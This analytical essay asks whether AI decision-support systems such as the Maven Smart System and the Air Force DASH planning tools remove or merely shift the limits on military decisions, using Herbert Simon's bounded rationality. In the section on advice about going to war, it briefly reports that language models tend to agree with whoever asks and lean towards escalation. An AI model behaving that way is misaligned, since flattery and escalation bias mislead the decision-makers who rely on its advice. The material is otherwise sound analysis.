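# Do AI decision-support systems remove the limits on rational military decisions, or move them?

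## Bounded rationality and military decision support

Bounded rationality means making decisions with limited information, computing ability, attention and time. The idea goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon, who contrasted it with standard economic theory, in which the decision-maker knows all the options, can rank all their outcomes and picks the best. Military commanders face severe versions of these limits. They work from partial reports about an opponent who wants to mislead them, their staffs have time to study only a few plans, and waiting can do as much harm as choosing badly.

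Armed forces now equip headquarters with AI decision-support systems, which give people analyses, predictions or recommendations but leave the formal decision to them. These systems sort sensor data, propose targets and draft plans much faster than a human staff can. Researchers and officers disagree about how this affects the limits on military decisions. Some hold that the software extends the capacity of a headquarters. Others think it moves the limit to the people who must interpret its outputs. A third view, rooted in older military thought, holds that the most important limits come from war itself and that analysis does not move them. Comparing these positions requires a way to tell when a limit on a decision has gone, and Simon's papers are the place to start.

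### Choosing what is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described choice in terms of a few elements. The decision-maker faces a set of alternatives and considers some of them. Each alternative *a* can lead to several outcomes. Each outcome *s* has a value V(s) and, given the alternative, a probability P(s|a). The textbook rule is to choose the alternative with the highest expected value, which is the sum of P(s|a) × V(s) over its possible outcomes. To follow the rule, a person must describe every outcome in advance, rank all the outcomes consistently, even when they involve goals with no common measure, and assign a definite probability to each. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or can, perform these computations in any complex choice.

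The phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957, in Simon's collection *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted his 1955 paper. That paper does not contain the phrase.

Simon proposed that people instead simplify the values. They treat each outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the dividing line is the aspiration level. They pick out a set of satisfactory outcomes, look for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie within that set, and take the first one they find. A year later Simon called this "satisficing".

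This method can greatly reduce the work. Simon tried it on two chess positions from the middle of a game. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but by looking for clearly won positions he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each case. He also described a mobilisation plan. Planners can check that a plan stays within the available workforce and steel-making capacity, and also require it to yield at least a certain amount. They can stop once a plan meets these conditions, without asking whether a better one exists.

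Much then depends on the aspiration level. Simon worked out how to set it for a person selling a house who must accept or refuse each day's offers before seeing the next. The lowest price the seller should accept on any day equals the amount they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one offer comes each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must take the offer on the last day. That offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the day before, the seller should refuse anything lower. The seller then has an even chance of selling that day, for $17,500 on average, and an even chance of having to wait for the last offer, worth $15,000 on average. The average of the two, $16,250, is the lowest price to accept one day earlier. A commander who can strike now or wait for a better opportunity faces a problem with the same structure.

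The calculation needs the whole distribution of future offers, which sellers and commanders seldom have. Simon wrote that a seller without it starts high, watches what offers come in and adjusts. More generally, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A headquarters whose software produces ten workable plans in the time it once took to get two may therefore raise its standard instead of deciding sooner.

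In his companion paper of 1956, Simon argued that organisms get by with simple rules partly because their environments have properties that make such rules sufficient. According to later work on satisficing, a satisficing rule can fall short of optimising when the decider knows the probabilities, but it can beat more complex methods when nobody can determine the best action. Extra computing power should therefore help a commander more with planning fuel and routes than with judging an enemy's intentions.

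Simon also distinguished between choosing sensibly within given limits, as in satisficing, and raising those limits. Decision-support software is meant to raise them, and its value depends on which limit was constraining the decision.

### Attention as the scarce resource

The 1955 paper treats information as something a decision-maker lacks and may have to spend resources to gather. In his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon considered the opposite case, in which information is abundant. He wrote that information consumes the attention of its recipients, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage along with Simon's remark that recipients in such a world bear most of the cost of information through the time they spend reading it.

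*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches at busy times. The office replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. This moved the limit from the machines to the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, and Simon observed that apparently no one had asked whether they could process the larger volume.

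*Information and Attention* cites a design rule that Simon drew from this. A computer or a new office reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. It can do that by storing material that others would otherwise receive, or by condensing it so that it takes less time to read. A designer should first ask how much the system will let the rest of the organisation leave unread.

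The political scientist Karl Deutsch, on the same panel, objected that attention is a series of operations. By Caulfield's summary, a person has to notice an object, track it, interpret it, decide on a response, carry it out and learn from the result. If that is right, a machine that speeds up noticing and tracking does only part of the job, and it may leave more objects for a person to interpret.

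### The limits on a commander

Call each such limit a bound. A bound is binding when easing it would improve the decision. Five kinds recur in military headquarters.

The most familiar limit on rational military decisions is a lack of reliable information. Commanders struggle to get accurate data on enemy forces and even on their own, according to a report on decision support by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Deception skews the data further. For example, a staff with photographs of forty enemy tanks may not know how many are inflatable decoys.

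Even with perfect data, a staff can compute only so much. Twenty aircraft can be matched to twenty targets, one each, in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and people working by hand will compare only a handful of them. Attention also runs short when sensors deliver more than people can look at. Drone video is the standard example, and the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software sort through it.

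Time pressure is greatest in a large air campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 American war against Iran, or about one every four minutes on average. Individual decisions could take longer than that because teams work in parallel and planners prepare some targets long in advance, but approvals had to keep up with the overall pace.

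Organisation is another limit. One officer knows what the radar picked up, another knows which aircraft have fuel, a lawyer knows what the rules allow, and somebody has to bring these together. Before the software that grew out of Project Maven, commanders had "eight or nine systems" to consult, said Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives Stanley's later count of the systems the software replaced as "six, eight, ten", so the number is approximate. Members of a group may also want different things, and Simon noted in 1955 that classical theory then has no single value to maximise.

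These limits trade off against each other. A staff with more time can gather more information, and one that calculates faster needs less time. Easing one limit can therefore ease or tighten another.

### What the software does

Militaries used decision-support software for decades before the current wave of AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish older rule-based programs from systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. A rule-based program, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, always returns the same output for the same input. It is often hard to follow how a learning system produces its output, so an officer cannot check it like a formula. Nadibaidze and colleagues also caution against taking the word "support" at face value, since some of these systems appear to reduce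 the human role.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is now the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes. Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands the following month (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

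The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. Klare's account of the Iran campaign, which draws on a talk that Stanley gave at a Palantir conference, makes it possible to follow Maven through the cycle:

- **Finding.** Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe the usual techniques: image-recognition models pick out tanks or aircraft, other models analyse signals, and language models write up the results.
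- **Selecting.** Commanders can ask for lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. Anthropic's language model Claude joined the platform for this kind of work in late 2024. The company has since lost its military role because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and others in its place.
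- **Planning the strike.** The software identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a target and generates a plan that covers the direction of attack and the munitions.
- **Approving.** Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone issues a strike order. They can select a target and the force to attack it by clicking on a screen.
- **Assessing.** After a strike the system goes through the damage reports and produces new target lists, within minutes.

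Stanley was describing functions, and at the vendor's own event. Klare reports no figure for how often the lists were right.

These functions differ under Simon's rule about attention. Merging eight or nine displays into one reduces what an officer has to look at. So does an alert function that Palantir advertises for MetaConstellation, another of its platforms. According to Wood and colleagues, the function notifies operators when conditions they have set are met. But a new list of targets that arrives minutes after the last strike gives an officer more to read and judge.

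Staff planning is slower. A staff analyses the mission and develops several plans, called courses of action, for the commander to choose from. It tests these against likely enemy responses, recommends one and writes the orders. Software can condense reports for the mission analysis, generate and rank plans, estimate the effects of weapons and draft the briefing. Maven, for example, proposes courses of action for strike units. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army research tool for generating and evaluating tactical plans when time is short. Corbett writes that current command software has no integrated simulation, so commanders cannot use it to explore alternatives during a live operation. In Simon's terms, the tool would enlarge the set of alternatives a commander considers. The work is unfinished, and early experiments showed practical constraints as well as benefits.

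Officers often describe the whole process with the observe-orient-decide-act loop of US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A force takes in the situation, makes sense of it, chooses, acts, and starts again with the situation it has changed. According to Wood and colleagues, decision support contributes to observing and orienting when it assembles a picture from scattered data. It contributes to deciding when it ranks courses of action. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) presents the loop as a way to seek advantage through faster sensing, deciding and acting. That advantage depends on tempo, the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions relative to its opponent. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, defended the use of AI against Iran in these terms, saying it helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

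A better recommendation improves a decision only if the person who receives it uses it well, and people can trust advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer approves a strike on a misidentified truck although the software is known to confuse trucks with launchers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts disregarding contradictory information as part of this bias, and says that heavy mental load, time pressure and high stakes make it worse. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it, as when an officer dismisses a well-founded warning because a computer produced it. Researchers now measure both tendencies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the general public on a target-identification task, with help from either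 an algorithm or a human analyst.

### Telling a removed bound from a shifted one

Speeding up one step does not by itself remove a limit on decisions. A limit is removed when easing it further would change nothing. It is loosened when it still binds but constrains decisions less than before. It has moved when another limit has become the binding one. An analyst can tell these cases apart by easing one limit, holding the others fixed, and checking whether decisions improve and which limit now binds.

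A hypothetical targeting cell shows how the test works. Analysts nominate targets, and officers verify each nomination against evidence independent of it. The officers can verify 15 nominations an hour. For simplicity, the example assumes that each verified nomination leads to one sound decision, so the number of sound decisions per hour is the smallest of three figures: the targets worth striking, the nominations, and the 15 verifications. The cell then gets new software, which increases only the number of nominations.

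| Targets worth striking per hour | Nominations per hour | Sound decisions per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | from 10 to 12 | from 10 to 12 | Loosened: nominations still bind |
| 12 | from 10 to 12 | from 10 to 12 | Removed: no limit on the cell binds |
| 100 | from 10 to 60 | from 10 to 15 | Shifted: verification now binds |
| 100 | from 20 to 60 | 15 throughout | No gain: verification was already binding |

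A rise from 10 decisions to 12 means the limit was loosened if a hundred targets exist, but removed if only twelve do. The size of the improvement does not show which happened; that depends on whether a thirteenth nomination would help. A shift always removes the old limit too, since a cell with 60 nominations an hour has no use for a sixty-first, but something else still limits its decisions.

The arithmetic favors the software by assuming that the officers can ignore 45 surplus nominations without consequence. At 15 an hour they spend four minutes on each, but if they have to clear all 60 they have only one minute for each, so some of their approvals will probably be wrong. A fair test has to measure the quality of the cell's decisions as well as their number, and a reported gain in speed at a single step is weak evidence of either. In real headquarters, the software's effect can seldom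 be isolated because new software tends to arrive with new data and procedures.

People sometimes say that AI "merely reshapes" the limits on decisions, which can mean two things. One is that total capacity does not rise, which is true of the cell that goes from 20 nominations to 60 and still makes 15 sound decisions an hour. The other is only that some limit always remains. This holds even for the cell that increases its output by half, from 10 decisions to 15. Some limit also remained after the telegraph and the radio, so the fact that one remains is no argument against the software.

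*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) extends Simon's theory to AI. It suggests that when analysis takes less effort, deciding what deserves attention and checking whether the analysis addresses the right problem can become relatively more important. The paper presents this as an inference and does not attribute it to Simon. Checking could become the scarce resource whether AI greatly improves a headquarters' decisions or only gives it more to read.

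## The case that AI extends military decision capacity

Supporters of AI decision support argue that military staffs spend much of their time searching and calculating, and that machines do both faster. A commander who gets more and better options sooner should therefore make better decisions. On this view, attention and computing ability limit decisions in most headquarters, and software helps by loosening those limits, even if others remain.

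### What slows a staff down

Imagery is the clearest case. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Keeping up with that one company would take tens of thousands of analysts, and the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more. The NRO (2026), which runs the US spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites in the last several years and expects this growth to exceed what human operators can handle. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report by advocates of faster adoption, concludes that no workforce, however skilled, can keep pace with the imagery unaided.

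Staffs also lose time putting data together. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before the software, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. These are an advocate's round numbers. On those figures, collecting the data in a tenth of the time would make the whole task about eight times faster. If collection were instant, the analysis would still take 3% of the original time, so the task could be at most about 33 times faster unless the analysis also sped up.

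Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that calculation has limited military operations since long before computers. In the Second World War, British controllers used a rule called the Tizzy angle to direct fighters towards German bombers. A controller drew a line from the fighter to the bomber, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter off at the same angle to the line, forming a triangle. If the two aircraft flew at equal speeds, they met at its tip. The rule saved several minutes per interception and raised the success rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude. In 2007, the US National Security Agency began combining intercepted signals with satellite images and raid reports, and processing them in Iraq. Information that had taken days or weeks to reach troops then took hours or minutes.

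Both examples support the claim that easing a limit on calculation can help. The British example is also a case of Simon's satisficing, since the controllers used a good enough course that they could work out by hand. They needed a well-chosen method and a reliable altitude more than computing power. Goldman and Grossman similarly think a good enough model in service is worth more than the most advanced one.

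### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The most widely quoted evidence comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, the US Army's rapid-deployment force, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history.

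In the exercises, soldiers practise the targeting cycle, beginning with simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets. Without Maven, staffs pass each request by hand from analyst to decision-maker to firing unit, and the Army's fire-support teams cannot easily get satellite data.

The comparison measures how many people it takes to reach a given level of performance. Probasco does not define that performance or say how it was measured, so it could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else. The evidence comes from interviews and from observing one development exercise in June 2023. Later accounts differ on the date. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the achievement in 2022, while CSIS links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The 2003 cell was also fighting a real enemy, without the next two decades of improvement in sensors and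 networks, much of which has little to do with AI.

If Cukor's percentages apply and 97% of the work of 2,000 people was collecting data, software that did all of it would still leave enough analysis for about 60 people. For 20 to be enough, either the software also shortened the analysis or the two headcounts cover different work. It is unclear, for instance, whether the 20 include the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers in the exercises. Supporters would still have a point if the reduction were much smaller than claimed, because a staff one-tenth the size would free 1,800 trained people for other jobs.

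The evidence on speed is similar. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between detecting a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. The defence news site Breaking Defense (2025) reported the remark, which was about an exercise. Another NGA official, whom CSIS quotes anonymously, said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it a further five times faster. Neither official said how many of the targets were correct.

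The officers closest to the system have been less enthusiastic. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, gave it a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Probasco found that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, and that after one change in the weather they worked with the developers to improve the model. The soldiers could still tell when the system was failing, which counts in its favour, but they were working at the pace of an exercise. The Army says it wants units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. Twenty people sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision.

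### How well the software recognises targets

A faster targeting cell is an improvement only if the software finds real targets. According to the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, algorithms can outperform people at identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

Special operators in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it, according to a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). They later got some use from it, although more than half of its detections were wrong. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

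In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Critics often cite these figures, but supporters can reasonably answer that less accurate software can still be more useful if it examines far more images. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles appear in a day's images and analysts have time to look at a tenth of the images. At 84%, they would find 84 vehicles, while software that went through all the images at 60% would find 600. This simplified example treats the percentages as the share of vehicles found and ignores false alarms, each of which someone would have to check.

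How much the software helps depends on where it is used. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, cites models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the models at first performed poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Americans gathered new images and had companies retrain the models overnight. By May the XVIII Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. According to Kraus, it sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

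The 2024 figures are now out of date. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment, but gives no newer accuracy rate. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the models can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy". In the March 2026 interview, Manson said the public still needed concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that recognition has improved, but no current figure for a calculation like the one above.

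Some supporters go further and say that better recognition saves lives. After a US drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if opposition at Google had not delayed the project. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the software's early use in Somalia, the first place the US military deployed it. Civilian harm rose after the software was introduced, though the increase may have had other causes, and these early models were wrong more often than right. Shabibi found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm.

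### The DASH experiments

Supporters also expect more options to produce better decisions. Suppose a plan's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best of three plans then scores 75 on average, the best of ten about 91, and the best of 300 more than 99, so most of the gain comes from the first ten. The gain depends on someone recognising the best plan, because a commander who picks at random averages 50 however many plans there are.

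The US Air Force tested planning software in 2025 in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force reported that in DASH-1, AI made planning seven times faster and produced no more mistakes than people did.

In DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team built AI tools to help staffs choose the best available weapon system for destroying a target they had already identified. The developers watched crews do the job without help and had two weeks to build the tools. The final session compared the speed, quantity and quality of work by crews with and without the tools. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staffs produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference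 in the rate of producing plans at 400-fold.

The two official accounts differ slightly on the quality of the AI plans. Claude said that some were not completely viable. Their errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, and took expertise to spot. The Air Force's own report, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rates the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had flaws.

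Henley adds that changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%. Invalid recommendations would have fallen from 30% to under 10%, so at least two-thirds of them came from one fault. Developers can correct such a fault once for every later plan. But plans from the same program tend to fail together, so having many of them gives a commander less protection against error than their number suggests. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of each 300 would be unsound, and the 400-fold figure does not include the time needed to find them.

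DASH-3, in September 2025, gave American, British and Canadian personnel a broader task. They had an hour to solve problems that cut across air, sea, space and electronic warfare. They might have to plan an airstrike, find new bases for aircraft whose own had been damaged, investigate a strange radio signal or protect a disabled navy ship. People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages on the commander's intent and the performance of missiles and jammers. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

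This is the strongest result in the supporters' favour, because it shows a gain in quality as well as speed. The software would help a commander most when nobody has the time or knowledge to judge the plans. If a staff writes three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one will be viable about 86% of the time. A commander who can tell which plans are viable would usually have one to choose even without the software. A commander who can't tell, and picks at random, would choose a viable plan 48% of the time from the human plans and 97% of the time from the best tool's.

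The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave many of the reasons for caution himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. Ohlund also said that "the computer does not forget," whereas many participants forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing.

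Supporters can reasonably reply that war is stressful and unfamiliar too. If memory fails under those conditions, it is one of the limits that software eases. But the 48% figure comes from this group working on this problem set, and a practised staff doing its usual work would probably do better.

The winning tool's developers had cleaned up the briefing's data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use, so some of the planning effort took place before the clock started. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and choosing the top scorer after the event tends to overstate how well it would do next time. Henley does not give the other tools' scores, the number of plans or the method of judging them. The Air Force sponsored the experiment, evaluated the plans and published the result.

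Weather caused the kind of error that Claude described in DASH-2, but the simulation didn't include it, so staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation for people to build on. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan.

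DASH-3 measured plans rather than the decisions themselves, so the published figures do not show whether commanders with the software chose better than those without it. They do show that search and calculation limited these staffs, and that software eased both limits within a year of experiments.

### Uses beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the larger gains may lie elsewhere. In *Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 CSET paper, they look for military work that depends on large amounts of scattered data, requires many people and limits how fast everything else can proceed. They work through two examples, neither of which is a finished system yet.

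One is ammunition. Maven has helped artillery units to fire faster, so they will run out sooner unless resupply also speeds up. Easing the limit on targeting has made supply the next limit. A staff now forecasts what the guns will need, collects stock reports from every unit, drafts an order and plans the deliveries. The stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already contains the planned targets, which determine how much ammunition the guns will need. With data on stocks, trucks and roads, it could also keep a draft order up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes.

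The other example is the joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day of air missions. It takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War.

| Stage | Hours before the missions | Work | Proposed role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's aims into direction for air forces | Not part of the proposal |
| Target list | 60 to 36 | Develop, nominate and rank targets | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one shared record |
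| Choice of weapons | 48 to 18, together with scheduling | Match each target to weapons and aircraft | Gather the information; experienced people keep the judgement |
| Scheduling | 48 to 18, together with choice of weapons | Assign aircraft, crews and tankers to all the missions | Generate the schedule |
| Orders | 18 to 12 | Set call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Write the documents |

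AI appears most promising at the scheduling stage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare this stage to the problem delivery companies such as UPS and Amazon solve every day, with weapons as packages and targets as addresses. Software could produce a schedule in minutes, and with human review the work might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18.

A faster schedule would also make late changes possible. Planners lock the target list 36 hours ahead, and adding a mission after that takes aircraft and tankers from other missions, which then have to change too. One of the pair saw this during the 2003 invasion, when General Tommy Franks had to wait three or four days to hit a few dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Mistakes should also become rarer. People may die if one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list while another is still using yesterday's spreadsheet.

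The delivery comparison is persuasive up to a point. It concerns the allocation of a force's own aircraft, fuel and crews, where the quantities can be known and it is clear what makes one schedule better than another. Simon's work suggests that extra computing should help most with this kind of problem. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede that UPS does not deliver in contested areas.

They see data, more than software, as the main obstacle. Suppose a target requires four missiles of a particular type, and a squadron has two suitable aircraft and two free pilots. The system cannot assign the mission without data on whether those pilots have qualified on that missile, and today somebody has to phone the squadron to find out. Units keep such facts in local spreadsheets and are often reluctant to share them. The winning company in DASH-3 had solved a small version of this problem by hand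 for 20 pages of briefing, but an air force would have to solve it continuously for every squadron and depot.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also list the risks. Officers may think less critically, trust the system too much and cross-check less because they assume the system has already done it. Leaders who see one step become faster may cut the time and people for every step. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the military also changes who decides and who checks, so their support for the case that AI extends capacity is conditional on those changes.

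### Advice on whether to use force

The most ambitious version of the argument is about the decision to go to war. A small group of political leaders makes that decision, and senior commanders advise them on what is possible, what it would risk and how the enemy might respond. These advisers have limited memory and time, and are prone to biases such as looking for evidence that confirms what they already think. Sjøgren (2022) interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and concluded that they rely on professional judgement, discretion and intuition for key planning decisions. Supporters of AI in the war room want it to improve that intuition, rather than replace it.

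They suggest that software could start by reducing the number of options. A 2023 American handbook on military decision-making advises commanders who are very short of time to have their staff develop a single course of action, and notes that the choice is often intuitive. A system that had compared many possibilities against terrain, weather, available forces and the civilian population could give the commander a ranked list to compare with that intuition. DASH instead increased the number of plans. By Simon's rule about attention, the shorter list is the better design for a busy adviser, if the ranking is sound.

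Software could also help commanders to picture a situation. Everyone reasons with a mental model that leaves out some features of the situation, and diagrams or simulated futures might show advisers what theirs omits. Finally, wearable sensors could use heart rate, reaction time and hours of sleep to warn advisers that they were too tired or stressed to think clearly. Fatigue limits decisions in a crisis, and this proposal requires no prediction about the enemy. It does require intimate data about the advisers, who would have to consent to its collection.

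Support for these uses comes from research on human judgement and from what the technology can do in other settings, not from trials in a real war room. The ranked list is also less well supported here than in air tasking. Data on terrain and on a country's own forces is plentiful, but the decision often depends on what the opponent will do, and past wars offer few comparable cases to learn from. Current models produce likely continuations of the patterns in their training data, which is different from predicting a particular government's next move. In the March interview, Manson adds that models tend to agree with the person asking and that several studies have found that they lean towards escalation. A system with these tendencies would reinforce the confirmation bias it was supposed to correct.

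## The case that the limit moves from gathering information to interpreting it

Most of the gains supporters describe depend on someone who can tell a sound output from an unsound one. Some scholars and officers think this person is now the limit. They accept that software finds and sorts information faster than a staff can, but they expect the main difficulty to become working out what the results mean and whether to act on them.

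### A chain of tasks

The argument assumes that a decision is a chain of tasks, that AI speeds up only some of them, and that the slowest remaining task then determines the speed and quality of the whole decision.

If all 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model took equally long, software that instantly completed one of them, drafting courses of action, would shorten planning by a thirteenth, or about 8%.

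The steps that AI speeds up change from year to year. Colonel Ohlund wants the DASH tools to become small programs that plug into a larger command system, and Breaking Defense points out that developers can write more of them for the other 12 steps. In the war against Iran, AI also sped up the delivery of warnings. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute, 2026) cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that intelligence that used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now took two or three seconds.

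The premise that the slowest task sets the limit holds exactly for a production line, where different people work on each step at the same time. When one team does the steps in turn, their times add up, so speeding up any step saves time. The slowest task also need not be the one that goes wrong. Suppose a staff has a 95% chance of being right about where an enemy column is and a 60% chance of being right about what it is doing there. If a sound decision needs both, and the errors are independent, the staff succeeds 57% of the time. Locating the column perfectly would raise that to only 60%, while raising the chance of reading its purpose correctly to 80% would bring it to 76%.

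These premises don't establish which task will be the slow or weak one, so the argument also depends on the claim that interpreting information is harder to automate than collecting and sorting it.

### Staff who test the picture instead of assembling it

Pfaff (2026) defends a version of this claim in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph published by the US Army War College in August. He argues that AI redistributes cognition among people, software and procedures. Machines take on more of the sorting, matching and flagging, and some propose explanations or plans. The staff spends less time assembling a picture of the battlefield and more time testing what it means and deciding what matters and how much risk to accept. Pfaff watched the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI targeting over four years, and he credits this redistribution for the reported fall in the number of people the corps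 needed.

He opens with an invented case. Sensors pick up armoured vehicles in a contested valley, too spread out to be defending and too irregular to be attacking, and the software flags the pattern as unusual. The soldiers consider whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They set the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and it updates its analysis as data comes in. Without AI, separate staff sections would have gone through the data by hand and might have dismissed the pattern as noise. With AI, the staff is better informed, but it also has to work out what the formation means, a question it might otherwise never have considered.

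Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying the type of a vehicle, has a right answer that more data and processing help to find. A mystery, such as what the enemy commander intends, may stay unresolved however much data arrives. If the software reports a tank, an officer can check the image, but there is no similar way to check whether a plan will work. Even the outcome is a poor guide to a plan's quality, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. A good track record therefore justifies less trust in a system's plans than in its image recognition.

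Pfaff's example is Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Grant left his supply lines behind and moved between two enemy forces with no protected line of retreat. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see the possibilities Grant saw, and neither man could independently estimate the odds. The move succeeded, although Pfaff allows that it may have been a gamble under political pressure. A staff that receives an equally strange plan from software has to decide whether it is an insight or an error, and more computing power may not resolve that question.

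Other errors are mundane but easy to miss. Pfaff says that Donovan, a planning platform from Scale AI, cannot calculate with terrain and distance, so it would guess how fast a unit can move. To catch a mistake, a reader of the plan would have to know that the figure was a guess.

Pfaff gives no measurements of how staff divided their time before and after the change, and he calls the older system in his comparison "an intentional straw man". His account makes the shift plausible but does not show how large it is. He also expects generative models to take over some interpretation, such as inferring a formation's purpose. That would move the limit again, leaving people mainly to decide which risks to accept.

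### Cheaper prediction and the demand for judgment

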